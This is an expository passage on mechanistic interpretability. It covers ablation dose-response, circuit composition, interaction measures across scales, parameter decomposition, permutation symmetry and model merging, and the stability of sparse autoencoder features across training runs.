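*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that compensate for an ablated part were active all along, and did not switch on when it failed, as the word "repair" suggests. On this account, ablation only removes what they were opposing.

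Suppose one part adds 3 to the output, and a later part reads that contribution and subtracts a third of it, so the output is 2. Removing the first part takes away a contribution of 3 but lowers the output by only 2, because the later part no longer has anything to subtract. This can look as if something has repaired a third of the damage, even though the later part follows the same rule as before. The interaction is 2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for an OR gate, although both parts are linear. Parts in a chain can interact without any threshold because the second part's contribution depends on the first.

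To distinguish a switch from a steady opponent, Ahmad and colleagues changed a part's signal by degrees. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to different doses, λ. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it has no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it has the value it would take for the opposite statement. A part that switches on only after damage should do nothing at first and then change quickly. A part that always opposes the neuron should change steadily, along the line

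E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later part's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the neuron, and γ is the slope. A negative slope means the later part counteracts the neuron.

Of the 81 later units tested, including neurons and pieces of attention heads, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 1/2 and −1/2 with a typical error of about 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

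This account also fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues. If the backup heads contributed 0.57 in the intact network and 1.68 without the name movers, the name movers may have been reducing that contribution by 1.11. The test that held the backups at their normal outputs doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because it would prevent either a switch or a release. The results at intermediate doses are better evidence, and they support steady opposition.

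The lines are averages over hundreds of statements, so they could look gradual even if the underlying effects were many sudden switches with different thresholds. Most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so we can't infer from the 52 opponents how common opposition is elsewhere.

Their scale also shows that the effect of "removing" a part depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to its average, 3, removes the difference. For a true statement, 4 is a dose of 1 and 2 is a dose of −1, so setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples its strength. For a false statement, setting it to 0 gives a dose of 3, which triples the correct signal. An interaction calculated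 with zeros can therefore differ from one calculated with averages, even for the same two parts.

### Joining two circuits

If the parts are whole circuits, we can ask whether joining two of them gives a network that has both abilities. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of about 58 million parameters, which they had trained to edit strings of symbols. Given A B C D, the tasks include:

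- copy: A B C D
- echo: A B C D D
- repeat: A B C D A B C D
- reverse: D C B A
- swap: D B C A
- shift: B C D A

For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few of the network's activations as possible while still reproducing its answers. The circuit consists of the activations the mask keeps, and every other activation takes its average value on that task. To join two circuits, they kept every activation in either one. The table shows the accuracy of some of the results.

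| Circuits joined | Task | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The accuracies don't add up. The repeat and reverse circuits each fail almost completely on the echo task, but together they get most of it right, much like an AND gate. In the last row, combining the swap circuit with the repeat circuit removes an ability the repeat circuit had alone, which looks more like inhibition.

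Mondorf and colleagues regard the new abilities as evidence of some modularity in the network. One of their suggestions is that the second circuit shifts the activations into a form that suits another task the network can do. A simpler possible explanation is that the whole network gets 99.9% on the echo task, so keeping more of its activations might help, whichever ones they are. Replacing the second circuit with a random set of activations of the same size would test this.

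The operation also differs from an ordinary set union, although Mondorf and colleagues use the union symbol. Activations outside both circuits need values, and these come from the first circuit's task. Joining swap to repeat gives the omitted activations their averages from swapping, while joining repeat to swap gives them their averages from repeating. The two results contain the same activations but can behave differently, so the operation fails Fine's permutation test. The loss in the last row of the table could come from the extra activations or from the change of averages. Setting omitted activations to zero makes the order irrelevant, but the researchers found that circuits made this way were less faithful.

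### One ablation on three scales

The accuracies in that experiment also can't go above 100% or below zero. The swap and reverse circuits score 27% and 96% on reversing, so no joined circuit could have scored their sum, 123%. Before concluding that two parts interact, we have to check whether their scores could have added up on the chosen measure.

In their bracket-closing example, "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents from the MLPs in the last two layers. The intact model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

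Measured in probability, the separate drops are 0.389 and 0.304. They add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability, while the actual drop was 0.501. We can also express the same four results as the logarithm of the probability, ln p, or as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which compares the probability of ">" with the probability of everything else.

| Measurement | Intact | One removed | Other removed | Both removed | Interaction |
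|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.547 | 0.158 | 0.243 | 0.046 | 0.19 |
| Log-probability | −0.60 | −1.85 | −1.41 | −3.08 | −0.42 |
| Log-odds | 0.19 | −1.67 | −1.14 | −3.03 | −0.03 |

The interaction is positive when measured in probability, as in an AND gate, but negative in log-probability, as in an OR gate. It almost disappears in log-odds, where the separate drops of 1.86 and 1.32 add up to 3.18 and the joint drop is 3.22. Whether the effects add therefore depends on the scale used as well as on the parts.

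Softmax raises e to the power of each token's logit and divides by the total, so the log-odds of ">" equals its logit minus a term that depends only on the other tokens. If each subcomponent raised the logit of ">" by a fixed amount and left the other logits alone, their effects on the log-odds would add exactly, which makes log-odds a natural choice here. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents, the model moved probability to other closing marks in particular. The earlier subcomponent also feeds into the later MLP, so the two are partly in a chain. The near-zero interaction could come from several larger effects that happen to cancel.

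Changing the scale doesn't remove every interaction. The margin between two names in GPT-2 small is already a log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), but self-repair still appears. In the pure AND gate, removing one part lowers the output as much as removing both, so no scale that preserves the order of the results can make the effects add.

A single pair of ablations is also weak evidence for additivity, even on a sensible scale. In the bracket example, each removal does damage and removing both does more than removing either one. Whenever this is true, we can find a scale on which the effects add exactly, because there are only four numbers to fit. To show that log-odds is the right scale for this model, researchers would have to find interactions near zero for many pairs of subcomponents and many texts.

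## When weights are treated as sets or sums

Researchers who decompose a network's weights often talk about the "subset" of weights that the network uses on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues do too, but say in a footnote that they use the word loosely. The weights form a single vector with no predefined division into subsets, and the aim is to divide this vector into parts that together make up the original. Taking the word literally leads to mistakes, as does assuming that any parts that sum to the original vector are adequate.

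### What a subset of weights leaves out

A set of weight values doesn't determine a network. In the earlier two-neuron network, the same four weights compute x in one arrangement and −x in another. We can fix this by recording each weight's position along with its value. A subset then keeps the weights at some positions and has zeros everywhere else. Some earlier methods looked for such subsets by training a mask that keeps some individual weights and removes the rest.

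Even then, a parameter component is usually not a subset, because several components can share one weight. Take the matrix that returns its two inputs unchanged, and write it as a sum of two rank-one pieces:

[1, 0 ; 0, 1] = [½, ½ ; ½, ½] + [½, −½ ; −½, ½]

The first piece reads the sum of the inputs and the second reads their difference. If a network has one mechanism for the sum and another for the difference, these pieces are the right parts, but no choice of positions separates them, because each 1 on the left is split equally between the two pieces. Each zero on the left is the sum of two connections, ½ and −½, that cancel, even though it looks like a missing connection.

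Recording positions also has the opposite fault, because it makes some networks look different when they are the same in every way that matters.

### Averaging two copies of one network

Suppose a layer has input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, and computes

f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

where η is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the neurons in a new order. If we replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, every neuron keeps its own input and output weights, and f stays the same. This is called permutation symmetry. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so the number of equivalent orders for a single MLP has more than 9,000 digits.

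The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has only two orders, but they are enough to show why this matters when we combine weights.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaging the two networks' outputs would give x, but averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero. More generally, if the swapped network's weights make up a share t of the mix, each of the original weights is multiplied by 1 − 2t, and the output is (1 − 2t)²x. As t goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from x to zero at t = 1/2 and then returns to x.

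Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if performance stays good all along the straight line between their weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the error on that line exceeds a linear interpolation between the errors at the two ends. In the example, both ends reproduce x perfectly, so the barrier equals the error of a network that always outputs zero.

Real networks have this problem because of how training works. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random starting weights favour no particular order of neurons, and that training treats all orders alike. Two separate training runs therefore often learn much the same features but assign them to different neurons. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises evidence that straight-line connections typically fail between raw weights but often appear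 once researchers account for the symmetries.

To do this, researchers align the networks before averaging them. One method pairs each neuron with the neuron in the other network that has the most similar input and output weights. Another runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons with similar activations. In the example, either method would pair P with P and N with N, so the average would be the original network.

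Reordering neurons works for some simple networks but often leaves a barrier between transformers, which have more symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also allowed for these:

- Rotating the whole residual stream changes nothing if every layer compensates.
- Attention heads can change places, since a layer adds up what its heads write.
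- Part of a head can become a separate head, provided that both attend in the same way and their outputs add up to the original. ReLU neurons can split in the same way.
- A head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product, so a change to one can undo a change to the other.

The last symmetry can ruin an average just as reordering can. If one model has a query weight and a key weight of 1, and another has −1 for both, the product is 1 in each model, but the averaged weights are both zero. Theus and colleagues therefore compared heads by their products. Using the wider set of symmetries, they found straight paths with little or no loss barrier between the weights of separately trained GPT-2 models, and between those of separately trained vision transformers.

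We can treat a layer as an unordered collection if its members are whole neurons rather than single weights. The collection is a multiset, because a second copy of a neuron doubles that neuron's contribution. Different collections can compute the same function, though, since we can replace a ReLU neuron with two copies that each have half its output weight.

Bürgin and colleagues studied designs that give positions a lasting role by fixing some of a layer's weights at the same values in every training run, so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable. They found that this doesn't always make each neuron learn the same feature in every run. Real inputs tend to vary in only a few directions, so a neuron that doesn't receive one pixel may be able to recover its value from others. Two neurons with different fixed weights can therefore still compute the same functions. Training will assign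 features consistently only if some assignments need much larger weights than others, since training tends to produce small weights. When the assignment is consistent, researchers can average separately trained networks without aligning them.

### Adding fine-tuned weights

Alignment is less of a problem when two models start from the same trained weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ₁ is the weights after fine-tuning on the first task, the difference

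τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

is called a task vector. In task arithmetic, researchers add the vectors for several tasks to the original weights, often after scaling them, or subtract a vector to weaken an ability. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's success to the shared starting point. If the fine-tuned models remain in the same low-error region of weight space as the original, the straight lines between them also have low error.

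Tasks can interfere even when their models start from the same weights. *Model Merging* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding interference, that each task vector changes the model's output only on data from its own task. This closely resembles the requirement in parameter decomposition that components can be removed without harm wherever they aren't important.

The condition has to hold when the other vectors are present too. Suppose a neuron starts with input and output weights of zero. One task vector raises the input weight to 1, and another raises the output weight to 1. Neither has any effect alone, because the other weight is still zero. With both, the neuron contributes ReLU(x), possibly on data from a third task that neither vector was meant to affect. The two weight changes act as an AND gate, so we can't detect the effect by testing the vectors separately.

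For small enough changes, the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. If ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight, then

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f · τ₁ + ∇f · τ₂

In this range, the effects of the task vectors add, so testing each vector alone is enough. The approximation fails for the neuron in the example because the neuron's effect comes from the product of two changes. *Model Merging* reports that accuracy after adding several task vectors was up to 5 percentage points higher when researchers fine-tuned a linear approximation of the image-and-text model CLIP than when they used ordinary fine-tuning. The gain for subtracting a task was up to 13 points.

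Evidence from image models also suggests that smaller weight changes are easier to combine. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) fine-tuned 14 such models on eight tasks and averaged the weights of 392 pairs. Models with more specialised pretraining had smaller and more consistent task vectors, and their performance changed less after averaging.

*Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026) notes that adding task vectors often causes interference between tasks. Many newer methods are designed to prevent this, but they have not always helped. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods on four families of language models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base model and all of the fine-tuned versions. Five more elaborate methods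 gave no gains and made the models worse when researchers didn't tune them properly.

*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) argues that considering only sums or other combinations of task vectors often limits the merged model. Adjusting the weights without this restriction, by gradient descent or even random sampling, could improve performance on standard tests. The best method depended on the models and the additional data available.

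These results show that vectors of weights can behave like additive parts when they share a starting point and don't interfere much. But a task vector isn't necessarily a single mechanism, because fine-tuning may change many mechanisms at once and the vector is only the sum of those changes.

### A sum that explains nothing

Parameter decomposition divides one trained network instead of combining several, so it doesn't need to align networks with each other. It is difficult because the weights, like any vector, can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Even an accurate and natural division may not be useful. For example, Braun and colleagues regard a neuron-by-neuron description of a network as perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long and made of parts that have several functions.

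Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each input in the training data has its own component, with weights that produce the right output for that input. Each of these components is labeled important on its own input and unimportant on every other. One more component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the others, is labeled unimportant on every input.

This decomposition is a lookup table, but it scores very well on simple measures. The components add up exactly to the network's weights, only one matters on any input, and that one reproduces the output perfectly. But the decomposition can be made without looking inside the network, and it doesn't help with new inputs.

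We can build a table like this for the network of two neurons and the inputs 3 and −2. List the weights in the order P's input, P's output, N's input, N's output, so that the network is (1, 1, −1, −1). The components are:

- For the input 3: (1, 1, 0, 0), which outputs 3.
- For the input −2: (−1, −1, 0, 0), which outputs −2.
- The remainder: (1, 1, −1, −1).

The first two cancel, so the remainder is the entire original network, even though the decomposition labels it unimportant on both inputs. Both invented components also use P, whereas the original network uses N for negative inputs.

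The output for 3 is right whether we keep only the component for 3 or keep every component, so neither test exposes the problem. The problem appears only when we keep some of the supposedly unimportant components and remove others.

| Components kept | Resulting weights | Output for the input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The component for 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| All three | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 |
| The components for 3 and −2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
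| The component for 3 and the remainder | (2, 2, −1, −1) | 12 |

We can also divide the same network into its two neurons, P = (1, 1, 0, 0) and N = (0, 0, −1, −1). For the input 3, only P is important. ReLU sets N's value to zero, so the output is 3 whether we keep all of N, none of it or any fraction. This division therefore passes the test that the lookup table fails.

### Why every mixture has to work

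Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) excludes such tables by requiring the output to stay the same whatever mixture of the unimportant components we remove. For the same reason, it counts two components as important when their effects cancel. If one adds 5 to a logit and the other subtracts 5, keeping fractions m₁ and m₂ of them contributes 5(m₁ − m₂) in total, so removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but most other mixtures change it.

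Two components whose effects cancel on one input should still both count as important there, because another input may need only the first. If we called both unimportant on the original input, we could not keep the first component for the other input without changing the original output.

Being able to keep parts for several inputs at once is what lets researchers combine explanations. Let S₁ be the set of components that are important on an input x₁, and S₂ the set for another input x₂. Write f(x | S) for the network's output on x when its weights are the sum of the components in S. Bushnaq and colleagues require that

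f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

This follows from the requirement about mixtures. Any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so keeping it should do no harm there. Joining the lookup table's components for 3 and −2 gives a network whose weights are all zero, so the lookup table fails. The division into neurons passes because joining P and N restores the original network.

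The language of sets is exact here because S₁ and S₂ are sets of components, not of weights. Unlike in the experiment that joined circuits for editing strings, the order of the union makes no difference, because a missing parameter component is left out of the sum and doesn't have to be replaced with an average value.

With this property, researchers could in principle start with explanations of single inputs, combine them into an explanation of a narrow ability such as closing brackets, and continue until they had explained the whole network.

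The requirement can be stricter than necessary when a component consists of several subcomponents. VPD first trains rank-one subcomponents and only afterwards groups them into components. If the canceling pair always worked together and belonged to one component, we would only need to remove equal fractions of the two, and their joint effect would stay at zero. VPD still tests them separately, so it may count more subcomponents as important than it should.

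### How well the decomposition holds up

Trying every mixture is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of a four-layer language model by searching for a damaging one. The search adjusted how much of each unimportant subcomponent to keep, making the model's predictions worse at each step. It had to use the same amounts for all 128 texts in a batch. The table shows how far the resulting predictions were from the original model's.

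| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, text from the altered model was not entirely nonsensical. After 160, its predictions were much worse than giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, which would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8. To reach 40, the altered model has to give almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

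The search during training was much weaker, making only three adjustments per batch, although it kept its result from one batch to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues started a new search for the test because training might have made the decomposition robust to that one continuing search but not robust in general.

They do not want complete robustness, however. One reason comes from theoretical models of superposition, in which a network has more circuits than neurons and each inactive circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.3, which may be harmless. But a search could remove the circuits that subtract and keep the roughly 500 that add, raising the total to about 5. All the inactive circuits would then count as important, even though an explanation that ignored them would be right in almost every case.

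Their other reason is that someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would choose components for their role in it, and would be unlikely to pick the exact combination that amplifies noise in an unrelated text. If this did happen, it would probably affect only a few texts. They suggest asking for robustness only to the removals that researchers would realistically make.

The argument about noise seems right, and it shows that a decomposition can be useful without passing the worst possible test. But it doesn't fully account for these results. The search had to use the same choices on all 128 texts, which was meant to keep it from fitting the noise in any one of them. A divergence of 40 could therefore reflect systematic faults in the decomposition, but with thousands of subcomponents to adjust, the search could also have fit the noise in the whole batch. Applying the damaging mixture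 to new texts would help distinguish these possibilities, because the damage would mostly disappear if it came from fitted noise but not if it came from a systematic fault.

The practical argument is also harder to apply to combining explanations than to editing. An editor can check the results of a few removals, but a full explanation of the network would depend on a very large number of unions. The cross-entropy results given earlier cover the two extremes, keeping only the important subcomponents or keeping all of them, while the unions that matter are in between. Random mixtures predicted text better than the important subcomponents alone, which is encouraging, but a union isn't random, because it contains groups of subcomponents that work together on other texts.

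Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this purpose. They think it could be made much more robust, and one of their proposals is to aim the search at sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the batch. That would test the union condition much more directly than searching through all mixtures.

### Products of sums

A decomposition could pass all these tests and still leave much of the computation unexplained, because the weights are a sum of subcomponents but the network's computation is nonlinear. In an MLP, the contributions of the first matrix's subcomponents add up to each neuron's input, and the neuron applies a nonlinear function to the total. The effect of one subcomponent can therefore depend on all the others that feed the same neuron.

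In principle, this could make the interactions very complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues expect them to be simpler in practice, because a network whose unrelated circuits interfered with each other would make mistakes. As a first check, they measured how often two subcomponents strongly affected the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most values were small compared with a subcomponent's interaction with itself. Many of the large values were between subcomponents of the same component, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which they suspect are partly due to a fault in the decomposition. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much any interaction affects the model's output.

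Attention contains a product even before any nonlinear function. As the earlier formula showed, a head's score has one term for every pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. With two of each, the score is

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

The model's second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so each head's score is a sum of 720 terms. Most of these terms are negligible for any particular pair of words, since only about 19 subcomponents across the layer's six matrices are important at a typical position.

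The score is additive in these pairs but not in individual subcomponents. Removing q₁ removes both q₁·k₁ and q₁·k₂, so the effect depends on which keys are present. If we calculate the interaction of q₁ and k₁ as we did for two parts of a circuit, the other terms cancel, leaving only q₁·k₁. Two query subcomponents have no interaction in the score. The natural parts of an attention score are therefore pairs, and editing a single subcomponent cannot remove one pair without affecting others. Researchers can still subtract a pair's term from the scores directly. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, that attention disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

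Softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention, and the pairs' effects on those shares do not add. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with equal scores, so each gets 50%. A pair that adds 2 to the first position's score raises its share to 88%, and a pair that adds 3 raises it to 95%. Together they raise it to 99%, whereas adding the separate increases of 38 and 45 points would give 133%. Changing the scale helps, as it did with the probabilities in the bracket example. The logarithm of the ratio between the two shares equals the difference between the scores, so the pairs' effects on it add exactly. A pair that raises both scores by the same amount has no effect on the shares, however large its term is.

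## Is there one correct decomposition?

Different methods of dividing a network usually give different parts, and even the same method can give different parts when run twice. Realists about decomposition think that a network has natural divisions, and that methods that locate them differently must be faulty. Pluralists think that one network can have several good decompositions, and that we should judge each by what it helps us explain, predict or change.

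### The case for each side

Interpretability researchers often assume realism without saying so. Williams and colleagues point out that they write about finding "ground truth network features" or carving a network at its joints. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for realism. They reason that a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities from its training data. Learning them gives the network an internal structure, and anything with structure has a description shorter than a list of everything it does. For a pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of positions. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure its ur-explanation. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations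 at each layer, in addition to its outputs matching the network's outputs.

Realists can add that some decompositions are plainly wrong, such as the lookup table that passes for a decomposition of the weights. They are also better placed to test their view than a biologist is, because they know every weight and can repeat any experiment exactly. Some may be encouraged by *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which counts representations that recur across different models among its evidence for such a theory. If separately trained networks arrive at the same representations, researchers are less likely to be imposing them. But the theory the paper describes is mainly about coarse statistics, so it may never show where one feature ends and another begins.

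The pluralist case draws on the philosophy of biology. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the one true level. A brain cell's firing is a single step in an explanation of a larger system, but it is also a mechanism with its own parts, such as ion channels. Which level matters most depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception. On this view, researchers should expect to find larger or smaller features depending on their settings, which seems a problem only if we assume that one of the settings must be right.

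The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person seeking it, including how much precision they need. Williams and colleagues accept that some decompositions are worse than others, since a bad one won't support prediction or intervention. Realism is also compatible with nested levels, because organs and cells can both be real if the cells make up the organs.

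A harder case for realists is when two decompositions have the same grain but cut across each other. Explanatory faithfulness, at least as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, can't distinguish between them because it compares whole activations. If the components from each dictionary sum to the activation x, both dictionaries are perfectly faithful, even though they divide x differently.

### Latents that split and latents that combine

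In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the realist hope for one correct decomposition testable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further).

Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one in a larger dictionary, was already a reason to doubt that there is one correct decomposition. In an early example from Anthropic, a dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting could just mean that larger dictionaries describe the same things in more detail. Leask and colleagues tested whether they also contain anything new by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight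 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

The effect of adding a latent to a smaller SAE depended mostly on whether the smaller SAE already had a similar one. For GPT-2, the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.7. Latents below it usually improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above it usually made the reconstruction worse because it then included the same information twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 elsewhere.

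So small dictionaries are incomplete, which a realist can accept. A dictionary of 768 latents is no larger than the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and nobody expected it to contain every feature. But enlarging the dictionary seems to make the latents less atomic, which is a problem for the realist. Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

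Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

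The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions miss nearly half of the variation among latents. They also don't show that the network itself divides the directions this way. Later layers might respond to the Einstein direction as a whole and never to its German part separately. The experiment does show that the latents of a large SAE share a good deal of structure that the dictionary, as a flat list, leaves out. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and atomic set of latents, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

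### The same data with a different random start

An SAE starts training from random weights, so researchers can change only those weights and see whether training produces the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports this test for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The two SAEs each had 32,768 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

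By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs the researchers trained. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

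The SAEs agreed more after longer training and less with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the older ReLU design also agreed more than TopK SAEs. Realists can reply that these differences come from the method, since the network stayed the same. Training an SAE can lead to many different solutions, some of which may be poor.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and measured how often each latent had a match in another run (decoder similarity of at least 0.7). The average was about 75%, but most latents had a match either in nearly every run or in almost none. The model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ from the Pythia study, so the 75% figure isn't evidence that SAEs have improved.

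The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, mattered less. They were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. This still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable latents did. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

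Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. To see how this could happen, suppose one run describes a three-dimensional space with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another run describes it with

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the whole space. But no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so none would count as a match at a cut-off of 0.7.

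They found signs of this in GPT-2. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions alone did about as well on another run. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also closely approximated those in other runs. This second result needs a baseline, because the unstable latents are effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction.

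Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data from known features that lay in a low-dimensional space. The SAEs recovered the space but not the individual features. The runs disagreed even though the data had a correct decomposition by design, so disagreement between runs isn't evidence that a network has no true features. Agreement doesn't prove that it has them either, because every run uses the same sparsity rule and could repeat the same mistake, such as feature absorption.

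### A steady number of weight components

Weight decomposition seems less prone to splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer model with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents available as in their main decomposition, a range from about 19,000 to 156,000. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, defined as those active at least once in every million tokens, with roughly the same sparsity and reconstruction. Elsewhere they give about 10,000 for the main decomposition, so the number presumably depends on what counts as being in use. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

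VPD doesn't keep splitting its subcomponents because it requires that unimportant ones be removable in any mixture. If it replaced two subcomponents with many specialised ones, leaving the supposedly unimportant ones on would make the result too large and point it in the wrong direction. A transcoder doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it can keep splitting.

A stable count shows that VPD stops splitting well before it uses all the components available to it, but runs with the same count could still have found different parts. The count may also depend on how the penalties are weighted. Giving more weight to VPD's frequency loss, which rewards some kinds of splitting, might raise it.

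Bushnaq and colleagues tried to check for splitting more directly by counting the parts of a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one. They defined a match as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. The share of parts with multiple matches was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents rarely match anything closely in another run, which would keep this share low even if they did split. The count of live subcomponents is therefore better evidence.

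They also compared runs that differed only in the random start. They matched each part in one run with the most similar part in the other, then averaged the similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity to the closest part in the other run |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
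| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

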